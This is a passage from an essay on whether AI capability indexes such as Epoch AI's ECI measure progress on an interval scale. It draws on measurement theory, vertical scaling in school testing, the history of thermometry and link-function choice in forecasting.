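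The sceptic's first premise is that a pass rate shows which model is better but not by how much. This is true of one benchmark, but under conjoint measurement, scores on several benchmarks can also show how far apart models are. Ballou calls it a misconception that ability must be ordinal because a transformed scale fits the scores equally well. The transformed scale keeps the models in order, but it no longer shows two steps in ability as equal when the same gap in difficulty offsets each.

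### The Rasch model and chess ratings

The best-known model with this additive form is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. It is the logistic model with all slopes equal. The probability of a right answer is σ(θ − δ), where θ is ability and δ is the question's difficulty, so the odds are e^θ/e^δ. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question.

Elo ratings in chess use the same formula, with an opponent in place of a question. If the players' ratings are S_A and S_B, A's expected score is

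1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, whether the players are beginners or masters, and one Rasch unit equals about 174 Elo points. The Bradley–Terry model makes the same predictions, but on a scale where doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. Elo ratings are logarithms of these strengths, apart from the choice of zero and unit. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in strength, as with logits and odds, and game results cannot be used to tell which description is better.

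However, game results can show which link function is better. Lewis notes that chess ratings switched from the normal curve to the logistic curve because the normal curve predicted too few upsets and the logistic curve's predictions were closer to the true rate.

Real test questions rarely have equal slopes. Allan Birnbaum studied five English-language tests with a sample of 3,805 people. The correlation between success on a question and total score, which reflects the question's slope, had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12 across questions. Sampling error alone would have produced less than 0.02. Test-makers who use the Rasch model discard questions with the wrong slope, which is partly why their data fit the model. Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, showed that applying the model to certain data that don't follow it compresses the estimates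 at low abilities.

Unequal slopes also break the first condition of conjoint measurement. Consider two benchmarks of equal difficulty, with slopes of 1 and 2. A model 1.1 units below that difficulty scores 25% on the first and 10% on the second, while a model 1.1 units above it scores 75% and 90%, so the order of the benchmarks by score differs between the two models. Some psychometricians have concluded that only the Rasch model can give an interval scale. But Ballou points to an extension of conjoint measurement in which a third factor, the slope, multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. This extension also gives interval scales if the data meet its stricter conditions.

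### Mokken scaling

Some researchers prefer not to assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. In Mokken scaling, each curve only has to rise with ability, so one may be steep at the bottom and another at the top. The data can still contradict the Mokken model. For example, one group of benchmarks might consistently rank the AI models differently from another group, which would suggest more than one kind of ability.

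Mokken scaling gives only an order, for the same reason that Lord's transform worked. If F_b rises with ability, so does F_b∘h⁻¹, and Mokken scaling gives no reason to prefer the original curves. A forecaster could use such a scale to show that a new AI model is more capable than its predecessors, but not that progress has been steady.

### Whether ability is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued that psychometrics goes wrong before researchers fit any models, because they assume that abilities are quantities without testing whether they are. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter, explains that from this perspective conjoint measurement is a sounder foundation than standard practice, and that adopting it would require major changes in psychology.

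Michell also raised a paradox. Suppose every question worked perfectly, so that everyone above its difficulty got it right and everyone below got it wrong. Ten questions could then sort people into eleven groups, but they would give no evidence about the distances between the groups. It seems odd that an interval scale exists only when the questions are imperfect. One possible answer, from Lewis, is that a smooth curve is more informative than a sharp threshold because it gives a probability of success instead of only a pass or a fail. This answer works only if the smoothness comes from ability itself and not from unrelated noise.

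Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in 2004 that fitting a modern test model does check the assumption that ability is a quantity. The model combines this assumption with others to predict people's answers, and if the predictions fail, this assumption may be the false one. They are right that scientists often test assumptions in combination. But a good fit is weak support for equal units, because a model with a transformed ability and transformed curves fits exactly as well. Support for equal units has to come from evidence that the items' curves share a shape.

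Checking the conditions of conjoint measurement would provide that evidence. This is difficult with ordinary tests because each person answers each question only once, so an apparent violation may be luck. Domingue (2014) improved a Bayesian method that estimates the probabilities of right answers while requiring them to satisfy the order conditions, and tried it on simulated data and then on a reading test designed to have equal intervals. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* found that, in simulated data, a test of double cancellation had little power to detect violations with 250 people but worked quite consistently with 1,000.

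AI benchmarks have an advantage here because a pass rate averages over many questions, which makes it a more precise estimate than one person's answer to one question. But the table of scores has many gaps. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score if it has results on at least four benchmarks, whereas each check of double cancellation needs three models with scores on the same three benchmarks, none of them near the floor or the ceiling.

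### Whether AI benchmarks share a shape

Epoch AI's statement that "The ECI scale is linear" depends on every benchmark following a logistic curve in ability, with only the difficulty and slope differing. Within each benchmark, whether it tests mathematics or programming, going from 50% to 73% would have to take the same gain in ability as going from 88% to 95%. Epoch AI publishes a plot of models' scores against their ECI for each benchmark, with a fitted logistic curve. These plots can expose a badly fitting benchmark, but they are not an independent check, because the ECI values come from a fit that already assumed logistic curves.

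Lewis points out that a straight ECI trend could hide a slowdown. If capability rose more and more slowly while each new benchmark was more sensitive to differences between models, scores could keep climbing at the usual rate. Less sensitive benchmarks could likewise hide a speed-up. The ECI can distinguish these cases because it estimates each benchmark's sensitivity, or slope, but those estimates rely on the curve shape that all benchmarks are assumed to share. Lewis suspects that steeper benchmarks contributed to the apparent speed-up in 2024.

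Lewis also called the choice of link function a relatively minor issue. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, the line fitted their scores about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic). Charlie, a commenter on the essay, asked how the choice could be minor if the argument about slopes relied entirely on the link function. Charlie suggested that the claim about the choice being minor concerned which shape the benchmarks share, while the argument about slopes concerned whether they share a shape at all.

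Lewis agreed with this distinction. He expected a different common curve to change the details but not the broad trend. But if the curves became steadily more distorted as benchmarks got harder, the distortion could have the same effect as transforming the whole ability scale. He doubted that the curves share a shape, mainly because he found it hard to believe that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all relate to general capability in the same way. He added that some of Epoch AI's plots look more S-shaped than others, and that the data are too sparse and noisy to identify the curve.

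His doubt is reasonable, but any departures from a shared shape may be too small to matter. He suggested using simulations to find out how much the curves would have to change to produce large accelerations or slowdowns. The ECI's trend would be fragile if slight changes were enough, and more trustworthy if it took distortions much larger than any visible in the plots.

Small distortions may matter if they all go the same way. Suppose that on every benchmark, going from 50% to 73% takes 10% more true ability than going from 27% to 50%. If all slopes are equal and difficulties are one ECI-style unit apart, the scores still fit logistic curves perfectly. But each unit contains 10% more true ability than the one below it, so the tenth unit is 2.4 times as large as the first. The choice of a common curve therefore matters little when the candidates are all symmetric, as the logistic and the cut-off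 line are, but it may matter if the true curve is lopsided.

### From answering questions to capability

Even if AI benchmarks passed every test of equal units, those units would measure how well models answer benchmark questions. Lewis's second objection is that this performance need not be linear in the capability people care about. A model that beats another at competitive programming with odds of 1,000 to 1 isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming. The relationship may also depend on the use. For an autopilot, almost all the value may come from eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors, whereas even a low success rate at making scientific breakthroughs could be transformative.

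Ballou uses an imaginary factory to show that two valid scales can space the same workers differently. The firm rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records the daily output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that the outputs meet the conditions of conjoint measurement and gives every worker a productivity score on an interval scale. Then an engineer with a stopwatch discovers that output is the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. The engineer proposes the worker's share as the measure of productivity, and the theorist's score is the logarithm of that share. Workers who are busy 25%, 50% and 100% of the time are equally spaced on the theorist's scale, but on the engineer's scale the second gap is twice the first. The firm has to decide which scale suits its purpose.

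Ballou notes that on an additive scale in education, raising a pupil's chance of a right answer from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability on a very hard question as on a very easy one. Someone who judges learning by the hours a pupil needs, or by how much else the pupil can then do, may reject such a scale as a measure of achievement.

It is also unclear what the common factor behind AI models' benchmark scores represents. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models. Standard factor models found one dominant factor, but it appeared to be largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns's alternative model treats size as separate from capabilities but influencing them, and it predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to more accurately than earlier models based on scaling laws. An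 index can therefore predict scores well even if it does not measure the ability it is named after.

Epoch AI explains the ECI's units partly by how impressive a gain should be. But on Ho and colleagues' original scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later change less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the modelling assumptions determine the sizes of the steps, which need not match anyone's impressions.

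Lewis accepts that people can judge some differences without a proper scale. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Similarly, capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. But such judgements can't rule out milder transforms, such as a square or a square root, which are enough to bend a straight trend.

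## Two earlier cases: growth in school tests and the measurement of temperature

School testers and physicists both had to decide what counts as an equal step on a scale. Testers have worked on the question since the 1920s, and their methods still give conflicting results on how children progress. Physicists largely answered it for temperature in the mid-nineteenth century. They had several advantages that testers lacked, and AI capability scales have only some of them.

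### Joining tests for different grades

Third-graders and eighth-graders take different mathematics tests, so nobody can compare their marks directly. To follow growth across the school years, testers build a vertical scale, which puts the tests for different grades on one set of numbers. In the usual design, as Tong and Kolen (2010) explain in *Scaling*, tests for neighbouring grades share some questions. Testers measure how far apart the two grades are by how much better the older pupils do on those questions. They link third grade to fourth, fourth to fifth and so on through every grade. The ECI similarly links easy and hard benchmarks through models tested on both.

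Converting a difference in marks into a distance in ability requires an assumption. In 1925 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a method that assumes ability follows a bell curve within each grade. Briggs's *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* demonstrates it on simulated pupils. On one question given to both grades, 49% of third-graders and 65% of fourth-graders answered correctly. The probits of these shares are −0.02 and 0.39, so this question puts the fourth-graders about 0.4 units ahead. The method repeats the calculation for the other shared questions and fits a straight line to the results. Thurstone's 1938 version starts from each pupil's percentile rank on the shared questions instead of the share of pupils who get each one right, as McBride and Wise (2001) explain in *Developing a Vertical Scale for the Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test (FCAT)*.

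Item response theory makes its assumption about the questions instead, giving each one a response curve of a chosen shape. Briggs simulated four grades of pupils whose answers followed logistic curves, with true gains of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units from one grade to the next. Linking the grades in a chain gave estimated gains of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. The method therefore works when its assumption is true, but testers of real children don't know the true gains, so they can't check their estimates this way.

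### Whether pupils spread out or draw together

Early educational scales often used the spread of scores within one age group as their unit. Thurstone, in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, objected that this spread changes from one age to another, so it can't be a constant unit. Testers then had to find out how the spread changes with age, and their methods gave different answers.

For most of the twentieth century, testers believed that children's abilities spread out as they get older. Then item response theory came into use, and on many of the new scales the spread stayed the same or narrowed with age. Hoover drew attention to this "scale shrinkage" in 1984, and in 1986 Yen found that the spread tended to grow under Thurstone's method and shrink under item response theory. The choice of method can therefore affect whether weaker pupils appear to be falling further behind or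 catching up.

Later work found a less clear contrast. In *A comparison of developmental scales based on Thurstone methods*, Williams, Pommerich and Thissen (1998) applied five analyses to North Carolina's mathematics tests for grades 3 to 8. Average ability rose in all five. The spread generally shrank under Thurstone's 1925 method, grew slightly under one version of his 1938 method, and followed no consistent pattern under the other version or under item response theory. Some of the sharpest shrinkage in earlier studies may also have come from problems in estimating the scales.

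North Carolina went on to build several editions of its scale by much the same procedure. Nicewander, Sukin and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental Scale for North Carolina*, a technical report on the fourth edition, compare the results:

| Edition | Spread in grade 3 (standard deviation) | Spread in grade 8 | Rise in average score, grades 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 11.1 | 11.9 | 31.8 |
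| 2002 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 2008 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 2013 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

The spread of pupils' scores grew by 30% on the 2002 scale and shrank by 9% on the 2008 scale. The rise in 2013 was small. The state had just moved some topics to different grades, and Nicewander and colleagues suggest that teachers had not yet adjusted, so the small rise probably doesn't mean that children had almost stopped learning. North Carolina decided not to use the 2013 scale.

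### How one set of pupils can do both

In *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth*, Schulz and Nicewander (1997) showed how the same pupils can spread out on one scale but not on another. They assumed an item response scale on which the spread was 1 in every grade and the average rose more slowly each year. They then converted the scores to grade equivalents, which express each pupil's level as the grade in which a typical pupil reaches it. On this second scale, the spread rose from 0.68 in grade 1 to 2.0 in grade 12. Typical pupils gain less each year as they get older, so the same lead in ability equals more years of schooling in later grades.

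Grade equivalents work like a calendar scale, with school grades in place of dates. The typical pupil gains exactly one grade a year by definition, so the straight line contains no information about learning.

Schulz and Nicewander found the same effect in the heights of 160 boys. Between ages 14 and 18, the standard deviation of height fell from 7.9 to 6.5 centimetres as late developers caught up. In age equivalents, it rose from 1.8 to 3.9 years. The average boy grew only one centimetre between 17 and 18, so at that age a one-centimetre difference in height counted as about a year. Everyone accepts centimetres as the right scale for height, so the boys' heights really did converge. Reading ability has no agreed scale, so we can't settle in the same way whether differences between readers shrink or grow.

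Some test developers decide what growth should look like before they build the scale. The makers of the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills expected yearly gains to shrink and pupils' scores to spread out as they moved up the grades, and they assigned scale values to each grade's median score to match. A chart of Iowa scores therefore can't be evidence for either pattern.

*The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* compares eight vertical scales built from the same pupils' answers to Colorado reading tests taken between 2003 and 2006. Because the answers were the same, changes in teaching can't explain differences between the scales. Growth slowed with age on all eight, but the amount of growth differed from scale to scale. All eight were built with item response theory, which makes their agreement on slowing growth less impressive. Grade equivalents would have shown steady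 growth from the same answers.

### The Black-White test score gap

The choice of scale can change conclusions that matter for policy. In 2004 and 2006, the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that Black children in the United States entered kindergarten only modestly behind white children in reading, and that the gap widened sharply in the first years of school. Most researchers had believed a large gap opened before school. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) examined how much the widening depended on the spacing of the test scores.

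Bond and Lang used two American surveys. The Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K) followed children who entered kindergarten in 1998, and their sample contained 11,414 of these children. The other survey covered the children of women in an older study and supplied about 2,800 scores per grade on a reading test called the PIAT. Bond and Lang defined the gap as the white average minus the Black average, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade.

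They then searched for transforms that kept the scores in order but made the gap grow as little or as much as possible. When they let each step between neighbouring scores vary freely, they got implausible scales with only one or two big jumps, so they used smooth curves instead, sixth-degree polynomials constrained to keep rising. They also looked for the transform that made early scores best predict later ones. For the PIAT, this meant matching kindergarten scores as closely as possible to scores on a vocabulary test taken before age four.

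| Scale | PIAT, kindergarten | PIAT, grade 3 | ECLS-K, kindergarten | ECLS-K, grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Depending on the transform, the gap on the PIAT could grow by 0.58 standard deviations or shrink by 0.18, with every child's score in the same order. On the ECLS-K, it could grow by anywhere from 0.05 to 0.64. The results varied this much because the two grades' scores barely overlapped. About 95% of children entering kindergarten in the ECLS-K scored below the lowest-scoring third-grader, so a transform could compress the younger children's scores while hardly changing the older children's.

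The extreme scales have large jumps separated by nearly flat stretches, which may seem contrived. Bond and Lang reply that early reading may work like this, if young children differ mainly in whether they can recognise letters, recognise words or understand a text. The scales they chose by prediction are harder to dismiss, and these also changed the results. The PIAT gap shrank slightly, and the ECLS-K gap grew by 0.26 instead of 0.35, with all of the growth after first grade. But the PIAT result depends on extrapolation, because 18% of third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner, so kindergarten scores could not be used to space that part of the scale.

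Bond and Lang also found that if no child had changed rank, changes in the spacing of the ECLS-K scores alone would have widened the gap by 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations. They concluded that scaling probably accounted for all of the growth up to the end of first grade and a substantial part of the later growth. One of Fryer and Levitt's findings held under every transform that Bond and Lang tried on the ECLS-K scores. After adjustment for a few measures of family background, Black children entering kindergarten did at least as well as white children.

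An outside measure could help to choose the scale, and in later work Bond and Lang tied test scores to adult outcomes. Some choice remains, because a scale tied to wages differs from one tied to the logarithm of wages. Bond and Lang regard the decision between them as a judgement about welfare.

### Thermometers that disagreed

The makers of early thermometers faced a similar problem. To mark a scale on a mercury thermometer, they put it in melting ice and wrote 0, put it in boiling water and wrote 100, and divided the distance between the marks into 100 equal parts. Makers of alcohol thermometers did the same. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book of that name by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, gives the readings of three liquids:

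| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers put these five temperatures in the same order and agree at both ends, but they space the middle ones differently. Dividing the tube into equal parts assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount with every degree. To test this for mercury, an experimenter would need to know the true temperature already. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Someone who wants to infer a hidden quantity X from an observed quantity Y needs the law X = f(Y), but can't test the law without knowing X. A link function from ability to pass rates raises the same difficulty.

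In 1772 the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing hot and cold water. His scale put boiling water at 80 degrees, so a correct thermometer should read 40 in a mixture of equal amounts of water at 0 and 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, which made mercury the best of the liquids. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree. John Dalton argued from one theory of heat that the true temperatures of mixtures were higher than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued from another that they were lower. De Luc's test therefore depended on which theory of heat was right, and nobody could check that without a thermometer.

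### Regnault's consistency test

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed far less theory. In work published in 1847, he checked whether thermometers of the same type still agreed with each other when he varied their construction. He called this comparability. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, they can't both be right, whatever the true temperature is.

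Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed to agree at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°, a mercury thermometer made with crystal glass read 360.5° and one made with ordinary glass read 354.0°. All of them had agreed at 100°, and the differences became large only well above that. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one filled with air about a quarter less dense than the other. They never differed by more than 0.3° up to about 340°. But not all gases were interchangeable. A thermometer filled with sulphurous acid gas (now called sulphur dioxide) differed from one filled with air by almost 3° at about 320°.

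Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault showed only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. His one substantial assumption was that a body has a single temperature at a given moment, which Chang calls the principle of single value. The test also might not have singled out one type of thermometer, since two types could each have been consistent and still disagreed, or every type could have been inconsistent.

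### Thomson's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought Regnault's air thermometer was good enough for practical work. But in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), he called its scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" because it depended on the behaviour of one substance. He wanted a degree that would be the same for any substance.

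Thomson took it from Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine produces work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, and Carnot had argued that the work from a perfect engine depends only on the amount of heat and the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson defined a degree so that one unit of heat passing from any temperature to one a degree lower would always produce the same amount of work. He fixed 0 and 100 to match the air thermometer and calculated the rest from Regnault's measurements of steam. A reading of 20° on the air thermometer became 22.2° on the new scale, and 200° became 180.4°.

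Carnot's theory assumed that heat passes through an engine without being used up. James Joule's experiments persuaded Thomson that some of it turns into work, and in 1854 Thomson redefined temperature. He made the ratio of two temperatures, T₁/T₂, equal to Q₁/Q₂, the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives out at the lower one. This became the Kelvin scale.

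On the 1854 scale, the work that a unit of heat produces in falling through a small interval dT is proportional to dT/T. On the 1848 scale, every degree corresponds to the same amount of work, so temperature is the sum of dT/T, or the logarithm of T. If this logarithmic scale is matched to the air thermometer at 0° and 100°, the air thermometer's 200° becomes about 176°, close to the 180.4° that Thomson had estimated from incomplete data. A body whose absolute temperature rose by 1% every minute would warm exponentially on the 1854 scale and linearly on the 1848 one. Thomson found the later definition more convenient, partly because it nearly matched an air thermometer with degrees counted from absolute zero.

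Nobody could build a perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson measured how much real gases cool when they pass through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would not cool, so they could use the amount of cooling to correct a real gas thermometer. According to NYU's notes, the corrections for air were at most 0.04° between the freezing and boiling points of water, and 0.41° at 300°. The thermometer Regnault had chosen for its consistency therefore agreed closely with the scale Thomson had derived from theory.

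### What AI scales have in common with temperature

Physicists had fixed points that stayed the same from one laboratory to the next, but school testers have to use groups of pupils. North Carolina's 2013 scale set the average of that year's fifth-graders to 450 and their standard deviation to 10, but another year's fifth-graders may be better or worse at mathematics. The ECI has fixed points, the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and a model can take new tests later as long as it hasn't been altered. However, fixed points set only a scale's zero and unit. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees still differed by 6 degrees in the middle.

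Regnault could also compare two thermometers directly by putting them in the same bath. School tests are harder to compare, because when two editions disagree, the cause may be the tests, the pupils or the teaching. AI models are more convenient subjects than pupils, because the same version can take many benchmarks without changing in between. Analysts could divide the ECI's benchmarks into two sets, fit a separate index to each, and check whether both indexes give the same distances between models. They could test METR's time horizon in a similar way with two sets of tasks. Disagreement would count against the scale, but agreement would not rule out an error that both halves share, such as a logistic curve of the wrong shape. Regnault's air thermometers, for example, agreed with each other but still needed Joule and Thomson's corrections.

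The ECI differs most from temperature in lacking a theory. Temperature appears in laws about heat, work, pressure and volume, which physicists can measure separately. Schulz and Nicewander wrote that the only non-arbitrary requirement for an educational scale is to keep performances in order. Capability in the ECI appears only in an equation for benchmark scores, and those scores can't fix its units on their own. The time horizon takes its unit from human working time, and prediction loss offers another possible link to something outside the benchmarks, but neither yet has a role like that of temperature in the theory of heat engines. Even a successful theory might not settle whether progress is linear or exponential, since Thomson derived two temperature scales from the study of heat engines, and one was the logarithm of the other.

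## Whether rival transforms give the same answer

Forecasters who can't show that one scale is right can still test how much the choice matters by fitting the trend on several defensible scales and keeping only the conclusions that hold on all of them. Bond and Lang's study of the Black-White test score gap took this approach.

To test this on AI scores, the forecaster chooses the transforms before looking at the trend, drops any that clearly fail to fit the scores, and fits a line on each remaining scale. The forecaster then converts the results back into dates and pass rates so that they can be compared. A one-unit gain in logits differs in size from a one-unit gain in probits, whereas "90% by next June" means the same on every scale.

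Statistical convention can be a defensible reason to choose a transform, but an account of how models succeed is a better one. Suppose a model fails a long task if it makes a single fatal error, and such errors occur at random, averaging λ per task. The chance of making none is p = e^(−λ), so −ln(−ln p) equals −ln λ. Statisticians call this the log-log scale, and progress on it is a straight line if developers cut λ by the same factor every year.

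Suppose instead that a model succeeds if any one of many possible approaches works, and that λ is the average number that do. The chance that at least one works is p = 1 − e^(−λ), and the complementary log-log of p equals ln λ, so it rises in a straight line when λ grows by a steady percentage. Both accounts are crude, but forecasters have no better one for the logit.

### Why curvature is fragile

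Suppose that a series of scores s(t) is straight on a scale g₁, so that g₁(s(t)) = a + bt. On another scale g₂, the same series is

g₂(s(t)) = g₂(g₁⁻¹(a + bt)).

The combined function g₂∘g₁⁻¹ undoes one transform and applies the other. It contains no data, yet it alone determines which way the trend bends on the new scale. A rising series that is straight in logits has these shapes elsewhere:

| Scale | Shape of the trend |
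|---|---|
| Percentage points | Speeds up until 50%, then slows down |
| Probit | Speeds up until 50%, then slows down, but more gently |
| Complementary log-log | Slows down throughout |
| Log-log | Speeds up throughout |
| Odds | Speeds up throughout |

A trend that bends one way on one scale can bend the other way on another. If three successive models score 50%, 75% and 92%, the gains in logits are 1.10 and 1.34, so progress seems to speed up. On the complementary log-log scale, the gains are 0.69 and 0.60, so progress seems to slow down. The third model would have to score 93.75% for the two gains on that scale to be equal.

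Commentators have disagreed in this way about real scores. In early 2026 Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, published charts of four benchmarks with exponential curves drawn through the percentages. A reply titled *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that such curves soon pass 100%. The curve for GDPval, which compares models' work with that of human experts, doubled every 237 days. It stood at 87% on 5 March and would have crossed 100% around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the eight latest models all scored below the curve. The reply concludes that an S-shaped logistic curve fits better and that progress is therefore slowing.

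The criticism of the exponential curves is sound, because they predict scores above 100%. A logistic curve fits better, but the same curve is a straight line in logits and an exponential in odds. Progress on GPQA Diamond can therefore be described as slowing in percentages, steady in logits or accelerating in odds. "Slowing" is correct only if each percentage point counts as the same amount of progress.

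### Five scores on several scales

An invented example shows how much the choice of transform can change a forecast. Five models, released at equal intervals, score 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% on a benchmark. Their odds of a right answer are 1/9, 1/3, 1, 3 and 9. The odds triple with each release, so the logits rise by ln 3, or about 1.10, each time. Suppose a company wants to know when a model will reach 99.9%.

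Let t be −2 for the earliest model, 0 for the middle one and 2 for the latest. The least-squares line's height at t = 0 is then the average of the transformed scores, and its slope is the sum of each transformed score times its t, divided by 10.

| | Logit | Probit | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (t = −2) | −2.197 | −1.282 | −2.250 |
| 25% (t = −1) | −1.099 | −0.674 | −1.246 |
| 50% (t = 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.367 |
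| 75% (t = 1) | 1.099 | 0.674 | 0.327 |
| 90% (t = 2) | 2.197 | 1.282 | 0.834 |
| Height at t = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.540 |
| Slope | 1.099 | 0.648 | 0.774 |
| Value at 99.9% | 6.907 | 3.090 | 1.933 |

Each line reaches 99.9% when t equals the value at 99.9% minus the height, divided by the slope:

- Logit: 6.907 / 1.099 = 6.3, which is 4.3 generations after the latest model.
- Probit: 3.090 / 0.648 = 4.8, which is 2.8 generations after it.
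- Complementary log-log: (1.933 + 0.540) / 0.774 = 3.2, which is 1.2 generations after it.

If developers release a new generation every six months, the company has to wait about 26, 17 or seven months, depending on the scale. Two more scales widen the range, with a wait of 6.2 generations on the log-log line and 0.4 on a straight line through the raw percentages.

The scores can't settle which forecast is right. If the benchmark has 100 questions, drawn at random from a large pool, the standard error of a pass rate p is √(p(1 − p)/100). It measures how far a score typically strays from the model's true rate by luck. Converting the lines back into percentages shows how far each one misses:

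| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Logit line | 10.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Probit line | 9.8% | 25.9% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 90.2% |
| Complementary log-log line | 11.6% | 23.6% | 44.2% | 71.7% | 93.5% |
| Standard error (points) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The probit line never misses by more than 0.9 points. The complementary log-log line misses the middle score by 5.8 points, only slightly more than one standard error. A chi-square test divides each miss by the standard error that the line implies, squares the results and adds them up. With five scores and two fitted numbers, a line is rejected at the usual 5% level if the total exceeds 7.8. The total is 0.1 for the probit line and 4.4 for the complementary log-log line, so the test rejects neither.

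If the same five percentages came from 1,000 questions each, the total for the complementary log-log line would be 44, and the forecaster could reject that line. The forecaster would need more than 8,000 questions per model to reject the probit line.

A sixth model would also help distinguish the transforms. The logit line predicts that it will score 96.4%, the probit line 97.4% and the complementary log-log line 99.7%, so a score of 96% would count heavily against the complementary log-log. But the curves separate only near the top of the benchmark, where its flaws matter most. A model that answered every question correctly would also score 96% if the answer key contained four mistakes.

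### How much data it takes to tell two curves apart

Statisticians worked on this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. In a typical experiment, they gave groups of insects different doses of a poison, counted the deaths, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination Between Alternative Binary Response Models*, asked how well such an experiment could distinguish a logistic curve from a cumulative normal one (logit from probit). They calculated the chance that a test at three dose levels would detect that the wrong curve had been fitted, and worked out how best to space the doses. Even modest sensitivity required about 1,000 observations, because the two curves agree closely except in the tails.

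Later methods for choosing between logit and probit have not done much better. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, describes a study by Chen and Tsurumi that tried five statistical criteria, including Akaike's. None of the five told the two models apart well when about half of the outcomes were successes. Only two worked when the split was uneven, and they needed at least 1,000 observations. Benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence for which link function is right when most models score near 50%.

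Experimenters know the horizontal positions of their points because they set the doses, but AI forecasters don't know the abilities of the models they plot. So if a line on the probit scale fits badly, the probit may be wrong or progress may have been uneven.

### Safe doses in toxicology

Toxicologists have had to extrapolate much further than AI forecasters usually do. Animal experiments use high doses, because a risk of one in 100,000 would not show up in any group of practical size, but regulators want to know which low doses are acceptable. A report from the UK's Food Standards Agency describes an early proposal to calculate a "virtually safe dose", at which the chance of harm would be arbitrarily small, such as one in 100 million. Its proposers recommended extending a probit line and considered this cautious.

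The estimated safe dose depends heavily on the curve. Suppose that a chemical harms 10% of animals at 10 milligrams, 50% at 100 and 90% at 1,000. If the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the dose, a logit line and a probit line both pass exactly through all three points. If a safe dose is one that harms one animal in 100 million, it is about 0.004 milligrams on the probit line (a probit of −5.61, 4.4 tenfold reductions below 100 milligrams) and about 0.0000004 milligrams on the logit line (a logit of −18.4, 8.4 tenfold reductions below). The two safe doses differ by a factor of 10,000.

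*Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* (Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam, 2009) found a similar gap in a method that a committee of the US National Research Council had recommended. The committee assumed that people's sensitivity to a chemical follows a log-normal distribution, which means that the probit of the risk is a straight line against the logarithm of the dose. Crump and colleagues compared the committee's example with a gamma distribution, another standard curve, and the two agreed fairly closely over most of the observable range. But at the dose where the log-normal curve gave a risk of one in 100,000, the gamma curve gave one in 100.

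Crump and colleagues then fitted three distributions to 198 sets of measurements of how people's bodies process chemicals. The log-normal was best by Akaike's criterion for 38 sets, the gamma for 77 and a shifted log-gamma for 83, and the differences were very small in most cases. Researchers had defended the log-normal because it often fitted the data, but Crump and colleagues found no sign that those researchers had tried other distributions.

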